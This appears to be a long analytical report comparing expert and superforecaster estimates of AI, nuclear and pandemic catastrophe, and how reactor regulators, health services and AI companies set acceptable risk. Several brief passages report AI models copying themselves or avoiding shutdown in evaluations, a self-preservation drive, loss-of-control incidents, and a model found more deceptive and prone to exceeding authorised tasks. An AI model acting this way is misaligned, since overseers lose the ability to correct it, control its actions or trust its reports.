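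Participants in the study looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. If participants correctly predicted their own reactions, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so most of the disagreement would remain.

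The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so 0.12% and 20% don't represent superforecasters and AI specialists in general.

### How the forecasts compare with events

Some questions in the 2022 tournament had answers due within a few years. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions it counts in total. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

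Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

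Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the specialists were further off than the superforecasters. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The specialists may have done better on AI partly because they were enthusiastic about a technology that turned out to advance quickly.

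Later forecasts of AI were wrong in the same way. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

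Todd also scored his own forecasts, including some informal ones, and found that most of those he got wrong had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Someone can be badly wrong about what AI can do and still be right about how quickly it changes the world. The sceptics' claims were more about the speed of that change.

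These errors are a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but they don't show that the specialists' estimates are right. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AI that can cheaply replace human labour arrives by 2070. Their median was 1%, up from 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption. The specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%, so the specialists' figure was six times as high even when both groups assumed that such AI arrives.

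The institute also tested whether accurate short-range forecasters held different views about long-range risk, and found no significant correlation for any of the hazards. The results so far therefore give little reason to trust one camp's forecasts for 2100 over the other's. More questions will have answers in 2030.

### Larger surveys of nuclear and biological specialists

The tournament had few nuclear or biological specialists, but later studies recruited more. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among a sample of the American public. The median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the project.

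This fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters suggests that the dispute isn't limited to AI. It could mean that specialists know about dangers that generalists miss, or that people who find nuclear war likely are more inclined to study it. The experts gave reasons that others can check. For example, their median estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 was 25%, and they thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, although several of the conflicts they considered most dangerous involve those regions.

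Such forecasts are hard to grade. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, but that is consistent with the estimate, since an event with a 20% chance should fail to happen four times out of five.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study of 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments.

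Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, a few months after they answered. Taken literally, the experts' figures imply a risk of 1.5% a year once that happens, or about 14% over ten years if it stayed constant. But an expert who expected this ability in the 2030s may have imagined a much more capable model passing the test, and might now think that passing it means less.

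The study also covered safeguards. The median forecast was a 1.25% risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With AI still this capable, the forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These conditional forecasts are more useful to a health ministry than a single total because they indicate which measures experts expect to work.

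### AI researchers, existential risk leaders and security professionals

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. More than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The survey measured agreement with statements and did not ask for probabilities, so its results can't be converted into a median chance of disaster.

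The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, and tended to believe that people could always turn it off. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things such as self-preservation. Field concludes that safety advocates should explain their basic concepts better. Low concern could also be the cause of the unfamiliarity, because people who think a danger is unreal have little reason to read about it.

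The leaders of the existential risk communities give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a private conference, the Summit on Existential Security, estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and combined two outcomes that some respondents wanted to separate. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

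People who work in national security have little professional stake in the existential risk field. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 of them, including current and former American officials, military officers and technical experts, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Forty per cent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050, so the median was below 5%. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Some respondents apparently expected this loss of control to happen without mass death.

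This survey is some of the best evidence that concern about AI has spread beyond AI safety, but it is not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the project, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying that several loss-of-control incidents involving leading AI models happened after the survey closed and would have influenced the answers.

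### Why the figures do not form a ranking

The table shows why it would be a mistake to rank all these numbers and conclude that AI is the greatest danger and engineered disease the least.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Nuclear specialists | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 8% |
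| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 concerned experts | AI causes extinction or lasting collapse | By 2100 | 20% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 sceptics | AI causes extinction or lasting collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Nuclear survey, 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | Before 2045 | 5% |
| Epidemic study | 46 biology and biosecurity experts | People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000 | In 2028 | 0.3% |
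| Conference survey, 2026 | 59 existential risk leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| Security survey, 2026 | 111 security professionals | AI kills at least 10 million people | By 2050 | Below 5% |

The two nuclear rows can mislead because they cover different outcomes and periods. The 8% forecast covers about 78 years and the 5% forecast about 20, so spread evenly they come to roughly 0.11% and 0.25% a year. The two groups of experts may well agree, because the lower annual figure is for a far worse event. Its threshold is 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, or 80 times the threshold in the later survey.

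Selection affects nearly every row. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship. Everyone at the February conference had been invited to an event about existential risk. People who think extinction is very unlikely seldom make a career of studying it, so specialists who answer surveys will tend to be more concerned than the evidence alone would make them.

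Superforecasters are a selected group too. They did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, and participants with high scores gave lower estimates of risk, which might suggest that the lower estimates are more reliable. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' answers, and that they were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters belong to a small social group and often discuss forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other.

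The wording of a question can also affect the answer more than the respondent's knowledge does. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. Staff at the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probability, but the tournament did not test this.

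Time will settle less than one might hope. Suppose someone considers the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction equally credible. If humanity survives to 2100, the specialists will have given that result a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%. The observer's confidence in the superforecasters should then rise only to:

0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%

Almost eighty years of survival would barely change the observer's mind. Forecasters, whether human or AI, can build up a record only on common events. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), but researchers still need to find out how that success declines on other kinds of question.

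The dispute had surprisingly little effect on what participants wanted to do. The tournament asked them to divide an extra 10,000 dollars among efforts to reduce different existential risks, and both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters ended up putting nuclear risk first when they divided 50 billion dollars in an imagined world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophe. They may have thought AI risk was smaller but underfunded. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also regarded a 1% chance of disaster as high.

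## How much risk each field accepts

Whether a 1% chance of disaster counts as high depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. They have to choose that level themselves, because forecasts can't supply it. American nuclear regulators published their choice in 1986. Health services use a price for a year of healthy life, while existential risk scholars usually multiply the probability of a loss by its size. AI companies have mostly avoided naming an acceptable probability.

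### Safety goals for American reactors

The American reactor safety goals grew out of recommendations by the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident. According to the text that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted, given in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000), a plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. Its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

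Two numerical objectives define "significant". For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Engineers need a full Level 3 assessment to calculate those deaths, so they usually rely on two simpler benchmarks. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* describes core damage frequency as a stand-in for cancer deaths and the frequency of a large early release of radiation as a stand-in for prompt deaths. The first two figures in the table are based on a yearly risk of about 5 in 10,000 for fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 for fatal cancer.

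| Event | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Prompt death of a person near the plant | About 5 in 10 million per year |
| Fatal cancer in a person near the plant | About 2 in a million per year |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |

According to Travers, the core damage benchmark may be stricter for most plants than the health objectives behind it. A core can melt without killing anyone if the containment building holds, as it did at Three Mile Island. But if each of the world's roughly 440 reactors barely met the benchmark, a core would be damaged about once every 23 years.

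The goals are targets that the NRC uses to write general rules rather than to decide whether a particular plant gets a licence. The legal test for a licence is "adequate protection", which has no numerical threshold. It depends on design, construction, maintenance and compliance with the rules as well as on calculated risk.

A separate regulation, the Backfit Rule, limits the improvements the NRC can require at existing plants. The NRC must require any change needed for adequate protection. Beyond that, it can generally order a change only if the change would substantially increase protection and the benefit would justify the cost.

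In 1998 the NRC's advisory committee suggested adding a numerical upper limit, above which the NRC would have to act immediately. The staff advised against it because the Backfit Rule already had a similar structure. At a workshop the next year, a representative of the consumer group Public Citizen feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules, while industry representatives feared that a formal core damage goal would be much stricter.

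### Small doses of radiation

Different rules cover the small doses that workers and neighbours receive in normal operation. High doses of radiation clearly cause cancer. Among survivors of the atomic bombings, the risk rises in proportion to dose, down to a dose of about 10 rem. Below that, researchers can't separate the effect from ordinary variation in cancer rates. The linear no-threshold model extends this proportional relationship down to zero, so that half the dose carries half the risk and no dose is completely safe.

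A common estimate is that each rem adds about 1 in 2,000 to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. The American limit for a member of the public is 0.1 rem a year from a licensed facility, about a third of what people receive from natural sources. If 100,000 people each received 0.1 rem, the model would predict:

100,000 × 0.1 × 1/2,000 = 5 deaths

About 20,000 of these people would die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone could easily change that total by more than 100. No study of this group could detect the five extra deaths or rule them out.

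Under the model, any dose may cause harm, so facilities must not only stay within dose limits but also keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that this principle has guided American practice for 50 years and that other countries have adopted it.

"Reasonably" means that cost matters. The NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable price (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. A shield that spared 20 workers half a rem each would save 10 person-rem, so it would be worth up to $52,000. At 1 death per 2,000 person-rem, this is about $10 million for each death avoided.

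### Are the radiation rules too strict?

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to revise its rules wholesale, aiming to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The order said that the linear model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" and told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead.

Critics of the model point out that cells can repair damaged DNA, so a small dose may do less harm than the straight line predicts, or none. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, also complains that people applying ALARA often treat it as an instruction to minimise doses whatever the cost. The NRC now agrees, and reports that plants generally spend much more than the NRC's own benchmark to avoid a person-rem.

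In *Recalibrating nuclear risk*, written for the World Nuclear Association, Lindberg argues that excessive fear of radiation has favoured fossil fuels, whose air pollution has killed millions of people. He wants regulators to weigh the risk of building a reactor against the risk of not building it. The NRC's 1986 goals already mention competing technologies, but neither numerical objective accounts for them. Lindberg's comparison gives governments a good reason to support nuclear power, but a reactor regulator has no authority to close coal plants.

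Defenders of the linear model reply that nobody has a better one. Guerra and Khlaaf accept that the evidence at low doses is uncertain, but the model could be wrong in either direction, and some researchers think it understates the risk. International scientific bodies have considered other models but kept the linear one because the others lack solid data on people exposed to low doses.

The NRC's own review supports them on this point. It found no scientific consensus on a safe threshold and cited an analysis that put any threshold for cancer at 1 rem or lower. Workers' current limit is 5 rem a year, so a limit set below a proven safe dose might have to be stricter. The NRC therefore proposed in July 2026 to keep the linear model and the main dose limits but drop ALARA.

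Under the proposal, facilities would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. They could also apply for higher limits on public doses in individual cases. The NRC (2026) said that ALARA added cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit". But even if the model is right, the harm from small doses is too small to measure, so the lack of a measurable benefit doesn't show that ALARA has no benefit.

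The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* criticizes the NRC for removing ALARA while confirming the science behind it. In E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), Representative Diana DeGette, who helped write a 2024 law to speed up nuclear regulation, opposes weakening standards "in the name of speed". The nuclear engineer Katy Huff doubts that looser rules would achieve that speed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026).

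The NRC's estimate of the savings supports Huff. The agency expects the industry to save about $9.5 million a year. If all of that went to the country's 94 or so power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, which is trivial compared with the billions that a large new reactor costs. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects clearer rules to help companies designing small reactors. Even so, there is better evidence that ALARA encourages some wasteful spending than that it holds back nuclear power.

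### What has changed since the order

The Department of Energy has already removed ALARA from the rules for its own reactors and those of its contractors, without a public rulemaking. The NRC's version could take effect in early 2027 if the commission finalizes it, according to ASNT, a society for specialists in industrial testing.

The NRC has also changed how it licenses reactors. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) describes a new route for advanced designs, which Congress required in 2019. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants who use this route propose their own risk measures and targets, and that probabilistic risk assessment becomes central to the application. This gives designers more flexibility, but the NRC has to evaluate the proposed measures and targets as well as the reactor.

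In October 2026 the NRC finished its first major change to reactor rules under the order. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that companies can now support an application with test data from military or Energy Department demonstration reactors. They must still identify any differences from those reactors in design or site that could affect safety.

Guerra and Khlaaf worry more about who makes these decisions. A February 2025 order gave the White House oversight of rules written by formerly independent agencies, and the May order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. A regulator under political pressure may accept more risk without changing any published number.

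None of these numbers apply to nuclear war. No nuclear-armed state has published a probability of nuclear war that it considers acceptable. In the 2024 survey, the nuclear experts' median forecast was about a 0.25% chance per year of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people, which is 25 times the core damage benchmark for a single reactor.

### The price of a healthy year

Health services cannot afford every treatment that would help people, so many compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. A treatment that gives 100 patients two more years each at three-quarters of full health produces 150 QALYs. If the treatment costs £3 million in total, each QALY costs £20,000.

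The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, long treated 20,000 to 30,000 pounds per QALY as its usual limit. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise the range to between 25,000 and 35,000. The limit exists because a very expensive treatment uses up money that would have bought more healthy life elsewhere.

Preparations for rare disasters can pass this test, but the result may depend on how often the disaster occurs, which nobody knows well. An imaginary stockpile costs 200 million pounds a year and, in a pandemic as intense as that of 1918, would save 200,000 people with 10 healthy years left each, a total of 2 million QALYs. Marani and colleagues estimated that such a pandemic occurs about once in 400 years. At that rate the stockpile saves an average of 5,000 QALYs a year at 40,000 pounds each, and fails the test.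 The standard method they used for comparison gave once in 235 years, which lowers the cost to 23,500 pounds per QALY, and the stockpile passes.

Discounting makes distant benefits look smaller still. The institute normally reduces the value of future costs and health by 3.5% a year, so a healthy year gained a century from now counts for about one thirty-first as much as one gained today. Many existential risk scholars accept discounting money because it can earn interest, but argue that a person's suffering matters just as much in a hundred years. Whether to discount health makes little difference to a ministry buying next winter's vaccines, but an enormous one to anyone who wants to protect people thousands of years from now.

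Public health's standards of evidence are also hard to meet for rare catastrophes. Medical reviewers trust randomised trials most, because chance decides who receives the treatment. No one can run such a trial for a pandemic that has not happened, or infect people with smallpox to test a drug. Since 2002, American regulators have been able to approve some drugs that were tested for safety in people but for effectiveness only in animals. They approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat this way in 2018. Health officials can therefore accept weaker evidence for rare dangers, though they usually need a special rule to do so. During an outbreak, they may have to act on even weaker evidence.

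Governments can leave preparation out of a yearly budget even when it is good value. If a pandemic like that of 1918 happens once in 400 years on average, a government that serves for four years has a 99% chance of never facing one. Without a pandemic, voters see no benefit from a stockpile, but they see the results of a new hospital ward at once. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. Some neglect of rare disasters may therefore come from politics rather than a calculation of costs and benefits.

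### Multiplying probability by loss

Existential risk scholars often start from expected value, the average result if the same gamble could be repeated many times. Let *p* be the probability of a loss, *L* its size and *C* the cost of preventing it. The rule is to act when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

American courts have used the same comparison. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident times the damage.

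Suppose an event has a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected toll is:

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 deaths

The NRC's figure for radiation implies a value of roughly 10 million dollars per death. At that value, removing the whole risk would be worth up to 80 billion dollars, and a programme that removed only a tenth of it would be worth up to 8 billion. The *p* in the rule therefore has to be the amount by which the spending would reduce the probability, which is usually harder to estimate than the risk itself.

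The rule becomes more demanding when the loss includes future people. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, a one in a trillion chance of extinction amounts to 10,000 expected lives lost. If only the present population counts, a one in a million chance amounts to 8,000.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom also suggested a rule of thumb called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an outcome without existential disaster. The rule avoids having to value different good futures. Someone who followed it strictly would accept almost any harm to present people in return for a slightly lower chance of extinction, but Bostrom presented it only as a guide.

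Nuclear rules limit the risk that can be imposed on individuals for the benefit of others. A reactor that provided cheap electricity to millions of people would still break the rules if it exposed one neighbour to more radiation than the law allows. Expected value in its simplest form doesn't protect individuals this way, because a large enough total benefit can outweigh any harm to a few people.

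### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Under a literal reading of the expected-value rule, tiny probabilities of vast stakes dominate every choice. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 version of Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to kill an enormous number of people by magic if the victim refuses. If the victim puts the chance at one in a trillion, the stranger can threaten a quadrillion people, and the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. If the victim lowers the probability, the stranger can name a larger number.

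The underlying view, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that any chance above zero, however small, of a large enough finite benefit is better than a certain benefit of any size. Most people find this absurd. A charity that followed it might abandon malaria prevention for a scheme with almost no chance of success.

It is hard to reject the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a smaller benefit that is certain. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why with a series of small steps. For example, a 99% chance of saving ten million people seems better than saving one million for certain. The same trade can be repeated, each time multiplying the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. After 2,000 steps, the probability is about 2 in a billion and the number of lives is 10^2006. If each step is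 an improvement, and improvements add up, the last gamble is better than saving a million people for certain.

The two ways to avoid this conclusion look strange too. One is to say that, at some step, no increase in the number of lives could make a slightly lower probability worth accepting. The other is to deny that improvements add up, so that the second option can beat the first and the third can beat the second without the third beating the first.

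Hayden Wilkinson goes further in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), arguing that people who reject the view may have to let their choices depend on events they can't affect. If the total value of all lives has a ceiling, for instance, saving another life matters less the nearer the world already is to that ceiling. A doctor might then need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before deciding how much risk to take with a patient.

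Others would ignore probabilities below some cut-off. In the 18th century the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. People do ignore such small risks in everyday life, but a cut-off fails when many of them add up. A regulator who ignored yearly risks of 1 in 10,000 would ignore the chance of core damage at every plant that just met the NRC's benchmark, although at that rate the world's reactors would together have a case of core damage about every 23 years. Defenders of a cut-off can reply that regulators should judge the reactors as a group, but they then need a rule for deciding which risks belong together.

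The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different answer to the mugger. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a trillion others, so a claim to have that power should start with a probability of about one in a trillion. The probability shrinks as fast as the threat grows, so the mugger gains nothing by naming larger numbers. But by the same reasoning, people should distrust good evidence that their choices matter for the far future, because anyone alive before a real extinction would have had that sort of influence.

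Most people who work on AI risk can avoid this dispute by giving Price's reply, that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Carlsmith estimated 5%. Even the superforecasters' median estimate, a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, implies about 30 million expected deaths among today's eight billion people, without counting future generations. A health ministry that believed this estimate would spend heavily to prevent such a risk.

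That reply works for the problem as a whole but not necessarily for every project. If a grant of 1 million dollars lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million, it saves an expected 80 present lives at 12,500 dollars each. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 10 billion, each life costs 1.25 million dollars. The best malaria charities save a life for about 5,000 dollars, and they can check their results. A donor who prefers the grant is relying either on an untestable judgement about its effect or on the value of future people. A small effect doesn't by itself make a grant a case of Pascal's mugging, since a single vote rarely decides an election either, but someone needs to show that many such grants together would reduce the risk.

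### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI developers rarely use expected value to decide whether to release a model. Instead, most leading companies have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links specific abilities or risks to specific safeguards. Anthropic published an early one in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable.

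Most of these policies use capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards whatever the estimated probability of harm. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The company did not have to estimate how many people would try or how many would succeed.

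A risk threshold is a level of probability and harm above which an activity must stop or change. Its difference from a capability threshold matters because, as Touzet and colleagues put it, capabilities are sources of risk and not the risk itself. The biosecurity experts, for example, forecast a 1.5% yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic once AI matched top virologists. Under a risk threshold, a company would have to say whether that figure was acceptable and how far its safeguards lowered it. A capability threshold lets the company install the safeguards without answering either question.

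There are good reasons to prefer capability thresholds for now. Testers can measure whether a model solves a laboratory problem, while estimates of catastrophe vary enormously. A company that had to meet a probability target could also choose assumptions that gave the answer it wanted. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose their capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

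Touzet and colleagues describe a system closer to nuclear regulation. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with levels of risk fixed in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave those levels to policymakers, since deciding how much risk to accept is not a technical question.

Thresholds also differ in what happens when a company reaches them. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but in February 2026 the company removed its unilateral commitments to pause. The usual argument for such a change is that a company that stops alone will lose ground to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. This may be true, but it makes the company's limit depend on what its competitors do. Nuclear utilities face this problem less because one regulator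 can impose a limit on all of them.

In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies when AI greatly speeds up the development of AI. The policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, and Anthropic based its statement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare than waiting for proof. But crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, because the pause commitments were gone. The threshold now works more like one of the NRC's safety goals than like a dose limit.

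OpenAI, by contrast, cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

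The decision is good evidence that internal standards can override a launch date, but weaker evidence of how much risk OpenAI accepts, because the company set the standards, ran the tests and could have changed either. OpenAI also did not say what probability of harm it would have accepted. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### What security professionals would tolerate

Few surveys measure both how much AI risk people expect and how much they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology measured both in its 2026 survey of national security professionals. Of those surveyed, 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pushing for American leadership in AI.

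But only 40% had put the chance by 2050 at 5% or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% believed the risk was below 5% but still at or above the most they would accept. Extreme forecasts therefore can't fully explain their concern. A 5% chance of 10 million deaths is an expected toll of 500,000, so a tolerance below 5% is not overly cautious by the standards of reactor safety.

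The question concerned the pursuit of American leadership, so the 61% did not necessarily want to stop AI development. Respondents who were at their limit might have preferred stronger safeguards. Of the 42 who completed separate questions on cybersecurity, 93% favoured mandatory rules to reduce AI risks in that field. Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, asked which "specific, well-defined capability thresholds" society should watch for. No American regulator has yet set an acceptable probability for an AI catastrophe, so each respondent had to choose one.

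## How warnings are raised and received

A careful threshold set by a company or government may protect nobody if the people who see it crossed keep quiet or aren't believed. In public health and reactor safety, the law requires people to report danger, and named officials decide when to issue a warning. A few recent laws require reporting in AI, but most warnings about it still come from companies, campaigners and employees who choose to speak.

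### From a local outbreak to a global emergency

Doctors or laboratories usually discover an outbreak by noticing something odd, such as several patients with the same unexplained pneumonia. Health agencies also search laboratory results, hospital visits, sewage samples and news reports for unusual patterns. Local officials investigate and inform the national government, which must assess urgent events within 48 hours under the International Health Regulations.

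Under the assessment, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours if an event meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, or there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza always requires notification. Officials can apply the test while they still know very little, because they don't have to estimate the probability of a pandemic.

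Some governments prefer not to report outbreaks. SARS was spreading in southern China by November 2002, but the Chinese authorities did not report it to the WHO until February 2003, just after a question about deaths in Guangzhou appeared on ProMED, an email list for disease specialists. Partly in response, governments rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005. The WHO can now take up unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them, and the government must reply within 24 hours.

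The WHO's Director-General then asks a committee of outside experts whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, and makes the final decision. The WHO made eight such declarations between 2009 and 2024. Some came late. By the time it declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in 2014, more than four months had passed since Guinea reported the outbreak, and almost 1,000 people had died. In 2022 the Director-General declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee advised against it.

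For years the WHO had only one level of international health alarm, so mpox and COVID-19 received the same label. On 1 June 2024, governments adopted amendments that added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", as the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* explains. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, according to the WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025), which lists 196 countries as parties to the regulations. The conditions for a pandemic emergency include spread across borders and a threat to the capacity of health systems, as MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) reports. A high risk of these is enough, so the WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full.

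The new level doesn't apply everywhere. The South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, explains that the amendments bound every member state that did not object by 19 July 2025. The United States and a few other countries formally rejected them, mainly to keep control of their own health security. The South Centre calls the rejections misguided.

### Plant reports and the nuclear event scale

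Reactor operators have less freedom to delay a warning. At American plants, they compare instrument readings with limits set in advance to determine which of four emergency classes applies, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency". They must tell state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and the NRC within an hour. They have four or eight hours to report less serious events, many of which also require a written report within 60 days.

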